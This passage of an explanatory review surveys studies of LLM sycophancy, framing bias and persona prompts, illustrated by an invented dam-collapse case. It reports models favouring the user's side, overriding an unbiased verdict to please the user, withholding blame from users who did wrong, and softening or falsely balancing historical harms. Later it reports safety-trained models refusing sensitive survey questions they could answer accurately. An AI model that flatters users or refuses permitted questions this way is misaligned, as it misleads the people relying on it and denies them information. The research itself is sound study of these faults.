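Besides adding viewpoints, an assistant can remove one, most obviously the user's. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes between two parties, about matters such as an overhanging tree, a loan or an untidy roommate. Each prompt contained both parties' accounts in full and asked the model to choose between "You" and "Them". They varied only which account was labelled "my side" and which came first.

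With the facts kept identical, changing which side was the user's shifted GPT-4.1's preference towards that side by an average of 9.3 logits (the logarithm of the odds). The smaller model Qwen2.5-7B shifted by 16.1. A shift of 9.3 could take a model from 1% likely to favour a party to 99% likely.

Instructions to ignore the user's identity, or to imagine not knowing it, left both models biased towards the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it overcorrect and favour the other party by 5.9 logits. In a separate test of 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, Christian and Mazor asked the models what they would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender. This also failed, because it moved their answers further from the decisions they actually made when the prompts omitted those details.

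People also find it hard to pretend not to know something, but a model, unlike a person, can put the question to a fresh copy of itself that doesn't know. In the disputes, Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and showed the copy's verdict to the original model. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict 79% of the time and Qwen 85%, and favouritism towards the user fell well below its level under any of the plain instructions.

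Some bias toward the user remained, however. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict in 83% of cases when it suited the user and in 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they had seen an unbiased verdict and overrode it, though "knowingly" may be too strong. The models also rarely consulted a copy about a dispute on their own initiative, and when they did, they often left out information it needed, so the researchers wrote the blinded prompts themselves.

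Self-blinding would help when a resident or a manager asks about the dam and says who they are. A copy of the assistant that sees the inquiry's findings but not the user's identity could say who did what. The assistant could then keep that account and adapt only its manner to the user. But blinding can't supply missing facts. If the user pastes in only the manager's version of events, the copy will judge a one-sided story without knowing whose side it is. The copy also has the same training as the original, so if the original favours official phrasing such as "shortcomings", the copy will too.

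### Turning the question around

The wording of a question can also bias the answer. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) compared positive and negative versions of the same question, such as whether men are more rational than women and whether women are more emotional than men. They tested eight open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On the BBQ benchmark, bias was about twice as large when the question was negative. On another benchmark, which counts harmful replies, the models gave more of them when the wording was positive. Testing only one wording can therefore mislead a developer.

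One remedy calls the model four times. The model answers the question, rewrites the question with the opposite slant, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revises its first answer. On the BBQ benchmark, this cut the average bias score by 93% and the gap between the two wordings by 92%.

Looking at the other wording accounted for only part of this. On questions about disability, Llama 3.1 8B started with a bias score of 7.0 (on a different scale from the one above). Having the model revise its own answer lowered the score to 1.5, adding the guideline lowered it to 0.5, and adding the reversed question lowered it to 0.2. For gender, the full method left slightly more bias than revision alone. The reversed question was more useful for making answers to the two wordings agree than for reducing bias.

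In the dam case, "Who failed in their duties?" would become "Who carried out their duties?" To answer the second question, the assistant has to go through each duty in turn, and it is hard to do that without noticing the two missing inspections. However, Lim and colleagues used only the ambiguous half of BBQ, where declining to pick anyone is always correct, so their BBQ results can't show whether a model would still name the operator when the evidence supports it.

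### One method, several models

Each of these methods did well in its inventors' own tests. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested a range of earlier prompting methods on four open models: Llama 3 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. In the main test, the models read 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun, and had to pick the person the pronoun referred to. The bias score, ideally zero, is the average difference in how often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is "he" and when it is "she".

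With the smaller Llama model, the score was 27.8% without any correction. Two methods that had the model explain or reconsider its answer worsened the score slightly, to 29.0% and 29.6%. So did two others that told the model to be fair or to act as an unbiased person and then had it review its answer. Replacing the sensitive words with neutral placeholders first did far better, with a score of 5.7%, though accuracy on the unambiguous sentences fell from 95% to 90%. Beginning the prompt with reversed stereotypes, such as a claim that most flutists are men, lowered the score to 9.3%, but this method uses one distortion to correct another.

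Sivakumar and colleagues also measured whether each model's pattern of bias across occupations persisted after the correction, using a correlation where 1 means no change. The placeholder method reduced the correlation from 0.98 to 0.69 in the smaller Llama model, but only to 0.95 in Mistral and 0.93 in Falcon. No method worked consistently across models, tasks and groups of people. A method could halve every bias without lowering the correlation, but the uneven results are still a reason for caution. Sivakumar and colleagues think models with better reasoning may respond better to such prompts. Results from their four models only partly support this, because the placeholder method changed the pattern less in the larger Llama than in the smaller one.

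The study came out before Multi-Persona Thinking, self-blinding and DeFrame, so it doesn't test them, but it suggests that a developer should try such a method on its own model and kind of question before relying on it. Every model in these experiments dates from 2025 or earlier, and current models may need less correction or respond to it differently. Two of the more successful methods, the placeholders and the blinded copy, hid information from the model instead of telling it to ignore what it had seen.

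### The dam example, step by step

A procedure for the dam could combine parts of these methods. The assistant would start from the inquiry's findings, without first writing a draft that might act as an anchor. It would then consider the collapse from several positions and ask of each one what a fair account would have to mention. Each position contributes points to check and has no vote on the conclusion. The results might look like this:

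| Position | Point raised | What the findings say | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | The regulator extended the licence despite the skipped inspections | Confirmed | Include it |
| Resident | The managers knew about the crack | Disputed | Say that it is disputed |
| Resident | People lost belongings and neighbours | Nothing | Mention it as a gap |
| Manager | The mine had a licence | Confirmed, because the regulator extended it | Already covered |
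| Regulator | The extension followed procedure | Nothing | Mention it as a gap |
| Farmer downstream | The waste may have reached the wells | Nothing | Mention it as a gap |

The farmer wasn't in the original story. Including someone whom neither the user nor the inquiry mentioned is a cheap way to look for harms that nobody has listed. The assistant might then write:

> The collapse destroyed 40 homes. The operator skipped two of its three required inspections, and the regulator extended its licence anyway. Whether managers knew of a crack is still in dispute. The findings you gave me don't cover other losses, such as belongings or polluted wells, or whether the extension followed the regulator's own procedures.

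The first three sentences also appear in the candid answer that used no viewpoints, so a model that is already candid would gain only the last sentence, which tells the user what to ask next. A model that tends to write "shortcomings" would gain more, because the resident's first point makes it check two findings it would otherwise have described vaguely.

### Poorly chosen viewpoints and bad mergers

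This procedure depends on choosing the right positions. If the assistant consults the manager, an investor and the regulator's press office, all three might describe the collapse as a regrettable failure of process, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Contrasting pairs have a similar weakness. A resident and a manager are a natural pair, but they may argue about the company without either asking about the regulator.

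The neutral persona was useful in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but it is no guarantee either. If the argument that no default is neutral is right, a "neutral member of the public" may be the assistant's default answer under another name. Extra personas also add less than they seem to. Five residents generated by one model aren't independent, because they all draw on the same training. This may partly explain why Xu and colleagues gained nothing from ten audiences.

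Merging the answers can go wrong even when the positions are well chosen. Suppose the inquiry has established that the operator skipped the inspections, and the assistant asks each persona how likely it is that this happened. The resident says 100%, the manager says 20%, and a member of the public who hasn't read the inquiry says 50%. The average is about 57%, so the assistant writes that the operator "may have" skipped inspections. Averaging makes an established fact look uncertain, and it gives the manager a reason to deny as much as possible.

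Looking for wording that everyone could accept is a subtler version of the same mistake. The resident, the manager and the regulator all agree that the regulator extended the licence, but only the resident stresses that it did so despite the skipped inspections. A summary of their common ground would mention the extension but omit the skipped inspections, which are why it matters. The assistant could also make the opposite error and report the crack as established because the resident is so certain of it. In all these cases, the assistant relies on the personas to answer a question that can only be answered from the findings.

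Chen and colleagues rightly told their model to weigh the arguments instead of counting votes. But the model that does the weighing has the same tendencies that made the correction necessary. Christian and Mazor's models had a sound verdict available and still sometimes wrote something more agreeable. An assistant could likewise fill in the table correctly and then, while editing the prose, change the operator's two skipped inspections back to "shortcomings". It should therefore finish by comparing its answer with the table, row by row, and restoring any confirmed point that is missing.

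## Whether an affected person's viewpoint makes models name more harm and blame

The sample answers about the dam are invented, and real models may behave differently. A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers would take an event with an agreed list of harms and responsible parties, ask a model about it plainly and then from the viewpoint of someone the event hurt, and count how many items on the list each answer mentions. None of the studies below does quite that. They change whose part the model plays, who tells the story or who seems to be asking, and they mostly measure blame, style or agreement instead of counting facts. Most of them also tested models from 2024 and 2025 that have since been replaced, so their results show what kinds of effect can occur but are a poor guide to what a current assistant will say.

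### Taking one side of a quarrel

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* includes a small experiment on how taking a side changes the blame a model assigns. The researchers chose 131 relationship disputes from Reddit on which people were so evenly split that their average verdict was neutral. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick judged each dispute as an outsider, as the post's author and as the author's opponent, on a scale from 1 (the author is strongly to blame) to 5 (the other side is strongly to blame). Each score is an average over 100 randomly chosen personas, which specified traits such as age, country and politics.

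| Whose position the model took | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| The author's | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| The opponent's | 1.82 | 2.28 |

As outsiders, both models blamed the author slightly more than the opponent. As the author, they shifted blame to the opponent, and as the opponent, they shifted it to the author. This was partiality, because if adopting a party's viewpoint had only made the models franker about wrongdoing, both roles should have moved the verdict towards whoever was really at fault.

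The scale could not have shown a general gain in candour, because it measures only how much blame one party gets relative to the other. A model that finds serious fault with both parties would answer 3, and so would a model that finds none with either.

GPT-4o's score moved more when it played the opponent (0.90 points) than the author (0.58), while Llama's moved more as the author (1.12) than as the opponent (0.43). Averaging a model's two partisan scores would therefore not reproduce its score as an outsider. Llama's partisan scores average about 3.06, which is on the other side of neutral from its outsider score of 2.71. Reversing the order of the answer options also moved Llama's outsider score from 2.71 to 3.05, nearly as much as playing the opponent did. The researchers didn't have people play the same roles, so the results don't show whether the models were more partisan than humans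 would be.

A persona's identity mattered less than its stake in the quarrel. In the main experiment, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the personas' age, gender, country, politics and personality affected how much the models blamed the author, but social class had no significant effect. The average for every group stayed on the same side of neutral in these three models, whereas adopting the author's viewpoint moved both GPT-4o and Llama across it. On this evidence, telling a model "You lost your house in the collapse" would probably change its answer about the dam more than telling it "You are a 60-year-old woman from the valley".

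### Survivors and officials

*Who Holds the Pen?* (Lamia, Hossain and Khan, 2025) used 197 real events from 2000 to early 2025, including plane crashes, disasters, wars and court rulings. The victim was often clearer in these events than in a quarrel, where the parties usually disagree about who the victim is. GPT-4o described each event from the perspectives of someone directly affected and someone indirectly affected. For example, it described the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended federal protection for abortion rights as a woman seeking an abortion and as a pro-life advocate.

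The directly affected personas scored higher for "exaggeration", averaging 0.458 against 0.384. The gap also appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.488 against 0.404) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.497 against 0.391). To calculate the score, the researchers had the model speak as each persona without mentioning an event, and describe each event without a persona. They then placed every answer on a line between the two kinds of language. A survivor who talks at length about being a survivor gets a high score even if every fact is right. The higher scores are therefore evidence of caricature, but they don't show whether the added claims are true or whether the models overstated the harm when they spoke as victims.

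The two personas rarely contradicted each other. Lamia and colleagues used another language model to estimate the probability that one answer contradicted the other, and for GPT-4o the median was under 1%. The highest scores came from political, military and moral controversies. In answers about the Illinois governor's decision to commute 167 death sentences in 2003, a victim's relative said it felt like justice "was erased", while a criminal justice advocate praised the governor's courage. They disagreed about the merits of the commutation, not about whether it had happened. Two answers with a low score can still differ in substance, because one may omit facts that the other includes, as when a mine manager doesn't mention the skipped inspections.

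The study also measured use of the passive voice, which can hide who did something. In the dam case, "Two inspections were skipped" is true but leaves out the operator. Passive constructions were slightly more common on average for the directly affected personas, with a ratio of passive to active subjects that was 0.025 higher, though the median difference was zero. They would be expected to be less common if speaking as an affected person made a model more likely to say who was responsible.

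Disasters may be an exception, but the evidence is thin. Among the ten events with the largest gaps in either direction, the two disasters together averaged more active language from the affected persona. One was the collapse of a gold mine in Badakhshan, Afghanistan, which killed 40 people in January 2019. In the paper's printed extracts, the survivor describes the shaking, the loss of friends and an escape through a collapsing tunnel, but names no cause. The government official says that the collapse exposed long-standing risks from unregulated mining and calls for stronger oversight.

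This is nearly the reverse of the invented dam example, where the resident named the operator and the regulator. Here the survivor described the harm and the official gave a cause, though the official didn't say who had failed to regulate the mines. The extracts are short, so the survivor's full answer may have said more. They also show why grammar is a poor measure of blame, since the survivor's line "The earth swallowed them" is in the active voice but accuses nobody.

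A more basic problem is that the averages mix victims with people who might be responsible. Lamia and colleagues counted people as directly affected if they were present, were harmed or had operational control. For a North Korean missile test, the directly affected persona was a North Korean military official, who said that the launch "was carried out with precision". For the FBI's closure of the file-sharing site Megaupload, it was the site's founder. Victims and responsible parties have opposite incentives when describing who did what, so separate results for each group would show much more clearly whether an affected person's viewpoint makes models assign more blame.

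Speaking as someone directly affected didn't appear to make GPT-4o more abusive. In the study, none of seven measures of toxic language differed significantly between the personas.

### Perspectives that appear only on request

Naming an affected group in the question may be enough to bring in its viewpoint, without assigning the model a persona. In *Whose story wins?*, Pelevina and Mervaala (2026) questioned ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral's chatbot about colonialism, climate politics and NATO in the Nordic countries. They asked in Finnish, Swedish and English between August 2025 and January 2026, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-5, and analysed the answers by close reading.

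When a question mentioned Indigenous peoples, the answers included perspectives of the Sámi, whose homeland spans northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, or of other Indigenous communities. Those perspectives were largely absent when the question was about NATO's enlargement, the oil industry in general, or even colonialism.

These answers named Nordic states, the Lutheran church and sometimes mining companies as colonial actors, and they associated Norway, Sweden and Finland with the forced assimilation of the Sámi. But they mostly left out how the colonised peoples saw it. Of the three models, only DeepSeek mentioned groups that had resisted. A default answer can therefore name responsible parties without including the affected people's perspective, so a test should score the two separately.

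Pelevina and Mervaala found that the slant of a question largely determined whether the answer contained harms or benefits, even when the affected group was the same. When they asked how NATO's growing presence undermines the security of Indigenous peoples, most answers described military land use, environmental damage and the marginalisation of local voices. When they asked how it improves that security, ChatGPT and Mistral wrote about better infrastructure, healthcare and consultation.

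The wording of questions about companies also affected the answers. When asked which companies bear the greatest responsibility for obstructing climate policy, the chatbots were critical and pointed to oil, energy and forestry firms. But when asked about "the responsibility of the Finnish forest industry", they largely repeated the industry's account of its own progress. "Responsibility" can mean blame or good corporate conduct, and the answers mostly used the flattering sense. One Mistral answer mentioned the Sámi, but only as part of the industry's account, saying that forest companies work closely with them to ensure fair practices.

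This is the best evidence in this group of studies that default answers leave out perspectives a model can supply on request. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers reported patterns instead of counts, didn't compare the answers with a fixed standard, and changed their questions between rounds.

### Changing who tells the story

Changing a dispute's narration can also change the verdict of a model that judges from the outside. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the narration of Reddit disputes, 24.3% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.5% after trivial edits. Third-person rewrites changed more verdicts (27.3%) than first-person ones (21.3%). Across both kinds of rewrite, GPT-4.1 changed the fewest verdicts of the four models (17.2%) and Qwen2.5-72B the most (30.2%).

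For candour, the direction of these changes matters more than their number. The rewrites produced fewer verdicts against one party alone, and more verdicts that everyone was at fault or that no one was. These two increases pull in opposite directions, since blaming everyone names an additional responsible party and blaming no one names none. Changing the narration made the verdicts less stable but not reliably franker.

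Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added single sentences that presented the narrator as the wronged party. Saying that the other person had "done this kind of thing before" changed 10.6% of verdicts, and some of those changes may have been reasonable because a history of bad behaviour is new evidence. But claiming to be wronged didn't always shift blame to the other person. When the narrator merely insisted on having done nothing wrong, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator rose by 1.9 percentage points.

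Whether a story is told in the first or third person can matter even when nobody can know who is at fault. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models, accessed in March 2025, interpreted situations such as a supervisor who has turned cold without explanation. When the user told the story in the first person, the models built on the user's interpretation in 13 of 36 answers and replaced it with a different, equally confident one in 3. In the third person, they built on it in 7 of 36 answers and replaced it this way in 6.

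Only 9 of the 72 answers left the matter open. The numbers are small and one person did the coding, but the pattern resembles the dam example, where the resident and the manager both treated the question of the crack as settled. Yuan and colleagues found a similar tendency without asking models to play a character. Moving from a participant's account to an observer's did more to change which conclusion the models favoured than to help them admit that they didn't know.

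### When the person at fault is asking

In many of these disputes, the user did something wrong and the affected person never enters the conversation. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested whether models tell users directly that they did wrong. They gave seven models 200 posts from the same Reddit forum, once as an account by an unnamed narrator whose actions the model commented on, and once as an ordinary message from the user.

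One post came from a juror who recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors during deliberations. The defendant got 18 years. As an outside evaluator, a model described the juror's behaviour as highly unethical and potentially illegal. Replying directly to the juror, it wrote that the encounter must have been surprising and that disclosing the connection "might have been beneficial". When it also had information that the user had been feeling sad, it wrote that some satisfaction was understandable.

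All seven models were softer on the user. Of the posts where a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld that judgement from the user in 27.7%, GPT-5 in 40.6% and Llama 3.3 in 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were much rarer. The default answers therefore left out responsibility that the models were able to identify. The models stated it when given an outsider's position, without being asked to speak for the person harmed.

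Part of the gap may arise simply because models withhold blame when nobody clearly asks for it. The evaluator's prompt asked for comments on the narrator's actions, while the user's message contained only the post. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed their instructions to give a verdict, judgements that the narrator alone was at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the answers to unaltered posts gave no verdict.

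That explanation doesn't cover the effect of emotion, because Li and colleagues measured it by comparing replies to the same user message with and without a note about the user's mood. A note that the user had been lonely raised the share of withheld judgements by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. If the same happened with the dam, a manager who wrote in distress about the collapse would hear less about the skipped inspections than one who asked calmly, even though the residents had lost just as much.

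A model can also take the side of whoever is asking. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which measures how far models go to protect a user's self-image, tests for this by presenting one conflict from each party's perspective and checking whether the model tells both that they are in the right. In one example, the original forum post is by someone who got angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. If the model sides with the child when the child asks and with the mother when the mother asks, at least one verdict is wrong, because the forum's label for "not at fault" puts the blame on the other party and a separate label covers cases where no one is to blame.

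Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) explains that this is a stronger sign of partiality than a single kind reply, because siding with both users requires inconsistent moral judgements. *FIGS* (2026) criticises *ELEPHANT*'s other measures because they record whether a reply is validating or indirect, but not whether that was warranted. They therefore count warmth as sycophancy and can pass a cold reply. Testing both sides avoids much of this problem, since a model can comfort the mother and the child and still give them the same account of who was wrong.

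Earlier conversations may also reveal the user's side to the model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 American students and had GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 explain political topics with and without that history. Students judged the explanations written with the history to be closer to their own views only when the model could infer those views. So an assistant that can infer a resident's position from past chats might favour it even without a viewpoint prompt. In a separate test of personal advice, access to the user's history made several models significantly more agreeable, but not GPT-5.1.

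### Swapping the attacker and the attacked

The facts in all the disputes above are open to interpretation. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) kept the facts fixed and changed only which country was responsible. Its 61 scenarios describe international crimes, such as war crimes and aggression, with blanks for the attacking country and the target. Each scenario ran twice with the same year and invented place names but with the countries' roles swapped, so Russia attacked Ukraine in one version and Ukraine attacked Russia in the other.

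Seven open models, several of them from 2026, classified the crime, rated its severity, defended the attacker and argued for the target. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers in each of 5,600 pairs. It scored each pair from 0 to 3 on five kinds of difference, including loaded wording, the seriousness of the harm and the assignment of responsibility, for a total between 0 (equal treatment) and 15.

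Answers to any two prompts differ somewhat, so the researchers compared pairs of countries in conflict or tension with pairs of fictional countries and pairs such as France and Germany. Every model was less even-handed about the rivals. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. On average, differences in wording grew the most, followed by differences in who was held responsible. For some models, much of the unevenness came from refusing to engage. In 22.3% of the pairs involving rivals, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries.

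This matters for viewpoint prompts because some tasks asked the model to take the harmed side. Both Qwen3.5 models were least even-handed when they argued for the country under attack, and the 122B version scored 6.4 on that task against 4.96 overall. Models told to speak for the victim did not always argue equally hard for every victim. Across all tasks and models, the answers favoured Ukraine in 176 of the pairs with Russia and favoured Russia in 28. Some of that lean may come from the judge, because the lean shrank when the researchers hid the countries' names.

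Abboud and colleagues then tested whether the user's nationality changed the analysis. Each prompt began with "I'm a law student", and some versions added that the student came from the attacking country or the target. Their index is the share of pairs in which the answer moved towards the user's country minus the share in which it moved away, so 0 means no overall lean.

| Model | User from the attacker, compared with no nationality | User from the target, compared with no nationality |
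|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.18 (significant) | -0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.16 (significant) | -0.06 |
| The other five models | -0.10 to 0.07 | -0.03 to 0.06 |

Two models softened their analysis for users from the attacking country, but none became significantly harsher towards the attacker for users from the country under attack. If that pattern held for the dam, a user who mentioned working for the mine might get a gentler account, while one who mentioned living below the dam would get no franker account than anyone else.

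The test is limited evidence about affected people, because a law student from the target country hasn't necessarily suffered anything, and the model is told who is asking but not asked to adopt that person's viewpoint. The contrast with the Reddit quarrels suggests that the difference between knowing who is asking and adopting their viewpoint matters. Telling GPT-4o and Llama to imagine being a party moved their verdicts in both directions, whereas stating a nationality had no consistent effect in most of the models tested here.

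### When the responsible party made the model

Candour may be harder for an assistant when its own developer helped cause the harm. The developer trained the assistant's default voice, and that voice may be vague about the developer's responsibility. None of the studies above reports separate results for people harmed by an AI system or by the company that made the model, so they don't show whether an affected person's viewpoint would make a difference in such cases.

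The design of *Poli-Bias* would adapt well to this question. Researchers could write a story in which an assistant gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, its developer has ignored two earlier reports of the same error, and it is disputed whether the managers read them. They could swap the developer's name between OpenAI, Anthropic and an invented company, then give each version to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They would ask each model to assess the story once with no assigned viewpoint and once from the patient's viewpoint, and count the harms and responsible parties it names and any claims that the facts don't support.

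If a model's default answer named rival companies but was vague about its own developer, and its answer from the patient's viewpoint named all of them, the viewpoint would have corrected an omission. If the second answer also said that the managers had read the reports, it would have added an unsupported accusation, like the resident's line about the crack. Counting supported and unsupported claims separately would show whether the model had become more candid or had changed sides. The blame scale for the Reddit quarrels could not show this difference.

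## Whether the default answer or the adopted viewpoint is more accurate

When an assistant answers differently in its own voice than it does as a resident, the difference doesn't show which answer is wrong. Both may be wrong, because an answer can leave out something true or add something unsupported.

Of the four main points in the dam example, the default answer gives two, the loss of the homes and the dispute about the crack, and makes no unsupported claims. The resident's answer gives three (the homes, the skipped inspections and the licence extension) but also makes three claims that the facts don't support, so it is more complete but less safe to rely on. The default answer's failure to mention the regulator does more harm to a homeowner deciding whom to sue, while the resident's unsupported claims do more harm to a manager wrongly accused of ignoring a crack.

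Studies of default answers mostly test for omissions, while studies of answers given from an adopted viewpoint mostly test for distortions. None of the studies below scored both kinds of answer to the same question for both kinds of error.

### Omission, false balance and agentless wording

A default answer can fall short of the evidence in several ways, and a check that catches one fault may miss another.

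| Fault | A version of the dam answer | What is wrong with it | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The collapse destroyed 40 homes. The operator had skipped two of three inspections." | The regulator's decision is missing | Compare the answer with a list of findings |
| False balance | "The inquiry says the operator skipped inspections, while the operator says it took safety seriously." | An established finding looks like one side of an argument | Check how confident the answer is about each claim |
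| Agentless wording | "Two inspections were missed, and the licence was extended." | Both acts appear, but nobody performs them | Ask a reader who did each thing |

Someone who checks only whether the answer mentions the inspections and the licence would pass the version that doesn't say who acted. The original default answer, which refers to "shortcomings in inspection and oversight", leaves out both what was done and who did it.

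Two of these are not always faults. Giving both sides is right when the facts are in dispute, as they are for the crack but not for the inspections. Leaving out who acted is right when nobody knows. If the inquiry had found a page torn from the inspection log and no sign of who tore it out, an answer that named a culprit would be worse than one that didn't.

### How often default answers soften the record

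*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) presents HistoricalMisinfo, a test built from 500 contested events in 45 countries and regions. Each event has two short accounts, one following mainstream scholarship and the other following a documented distortion by a government or political movement. One event is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals. Soviet officials kept quiet about it or called it a small industrial accident.

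The researchers asked five mid-sized models about each event in 11 settings, including a plain question, a history textbook, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account. With neutral prompts, they judged that most answers were, and the share that were not ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral 7B.

Depending on the model, between 0.8% and 4.2% of failures endorsed the distortion outright. Softening was much more common. In 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, the answer mentioned the event but removed or toned down its worst facts, and 28.5% were cases of false balance. As an example of softening, Ortu and colleagues describe an answer that calls a state-orchestrated famine "agricultural difficulties".

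These categories don't quite match the three faults. The softening category includes euphemism and passive wording as well as missing facts, so the figures can't show whether a model left out the act or only the actor. The false-balance category includes answers that presented opposing arguments without saying which was right. Some of these answers were only following the prompt, since one of the 11 settings included a request for debate arguments.

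The setting made a large difference. Models failed most often in social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and least often in fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages. A model therefore has no single default answer to compare with the resident's. Asking for a fact check of the dam collapse might be enough to make the model mention the regulator again, without any persona. Models can also invent things in their default answers. When asked for a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model described a dam breach that swept away villages and killed hundreds, instead of the explosion at Kyshtym.

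The exact rates are uncertain. GPT-4.1-mini failed 8.3% or 28.2% of the time, depending on which model judged it. The three judges gave the same detailed score in only 59% of cases. No professional historians helped write the reference accounts.

Human experts found a similar pattern in Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues' *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (2026). The study tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025 on 30 topics from 15 countries. One group of experts wrote a reference paragraph on each topic, and a second group scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5. Average neutrality scores by country ranged from 3.75 to 4.69. Balance scores, which measured whether an answer included the relevant actors and sides, were mostly lower and fell to 3.38 for Peru.

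The chatbots often wrote of "long-standing tensions" in West Papua without conveying the large number of allegations of abuse against Indonesian security forces. They described low spending and staff shortages in Romanian hospitals but largely omitted a series of fires and corruption cases. Dragomir and colleagues conclude that the chatbots are "more precise on laws than on those who break or bend them". Short paragraphs always lose detail, but the experts' reference texts were also single paragraphs.

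Several chatbots did give detailed accounts of how Egyptian police entrap gay people online, raid their homes and subject them to forced medical examinations. Dragomir and colleagues attribute this detail to decades of reporting by human rights groups and journalists. If they are right, some omissions on other topics result from sparse reporting rather than caution. Adopting a persona can't fix those omissions, because a model answering as a West Papuan villager was trained on the same sparse reporting.

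### Answers that a model holds back

In other cases a model withholds an answer it could have given. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 26 models with opinion surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Of the 864 questions, 29 covered topics that safety training often targets, such as acceptance of gay people and attitudes to domestic violence. The researchers asked each question in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to imagine being someone of a given nationality, and as a question about how an average person of that nationality would respond.

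They measured accuracy as closeness to the national average:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option)

If a country averages 1.6 on a four-point scale and the model answers 2.2, the score is 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8. The score measures how well a model reports public opinion, which may be wrong about the facts.

Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Even when a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues could read the probabilities it gave to each answer option. These matched the surveys slightly better than the answers models gave to sensitive questions when they didn't refuse (0.718 against 0.690). The researchers call this the "alignment veto". When they suppressed the internal signal for refusal, the model gave the answer those probabilities had favoured.

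Asking models about an average person lowered refusals and raised accuracy on the sensitive questions. The gain in accuracy was 2.6 times as large as the gain from asking the model to be that person. Models without the later training gained almost nothing, which suggests that the wording avoided a learned refusal and didn't add knowledge. However, the answers also clustered around the average, and their distance from the full spread of human opinion rose from 0.435 to 0.451, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. In a country split between strong approval and strong disapproval, the answer might be mild disagreement.

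This is the best evidence here that a default answer can leave out something the model has already worked out, but it covers a narrow range of topics. The difference in average accuracy between refused and given answers disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. On nine of the original 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but inaccurately, so there was no refusal to bypass. For the dam, the result supports asking "What would most residents say?" rather than telling the model "You are a resident", as does the finding by Li, Wang and colleagues that models were least biased when they predicted a person's choice.

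### Default answers that already lean towards the victim

At least for everyday wrongs, some default answers already emphasise the victim more than people do. People who argue for asking as a resident often assume instead that the default answer favours institutions.

In *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025) collected 101 ambiguous incidents from online forums and asked four models and 104 people in the United States whether each was sexist, and why. They recorded each answer's verdict and whose situation it discussed.

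| Share of answers that | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss the outcome for the victim | 15% | 26% | 84% | 82% | 95% |
| Discuss the accused person's intentions or background | 28% | 35% | 34% | 43% | 41% |
| Call the incident sexist | 53% | 36% | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| Call it not sexist | 38% | 49% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Say that it depends | 6% | 11% | 32% | 22% | 26% |

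The three newer models discussed the victim five or six times as often as people did. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 called the incidents sexist about as often as people did, and Llama 3.1 did so only somewhat more often. The larger difference was that the models answered "it depends" more often and "not sexist" less often. An answer could count as discussing the victim even if it found no harm to her, so discussing her didn't necessarily mean siding with her.

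Differences in answer length probably explain part of the gap. One participant answered only "hell no because it's true", while the models wrote paragraphs, which had room to consider everyone involved. Aoyagui and colleagues also didn't treat the human answers as correct, so the study shows that the models focused on different things than people did, but not whose focus was more appropriate. The four models tested are also now old.

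Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, used a case with a right answer. People tend to rate a victim as more moral than an otherwise identical person who was not harmed, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. In Liu's story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. Lucia behaves the same way in both versions, so her moral character should get the same rating.

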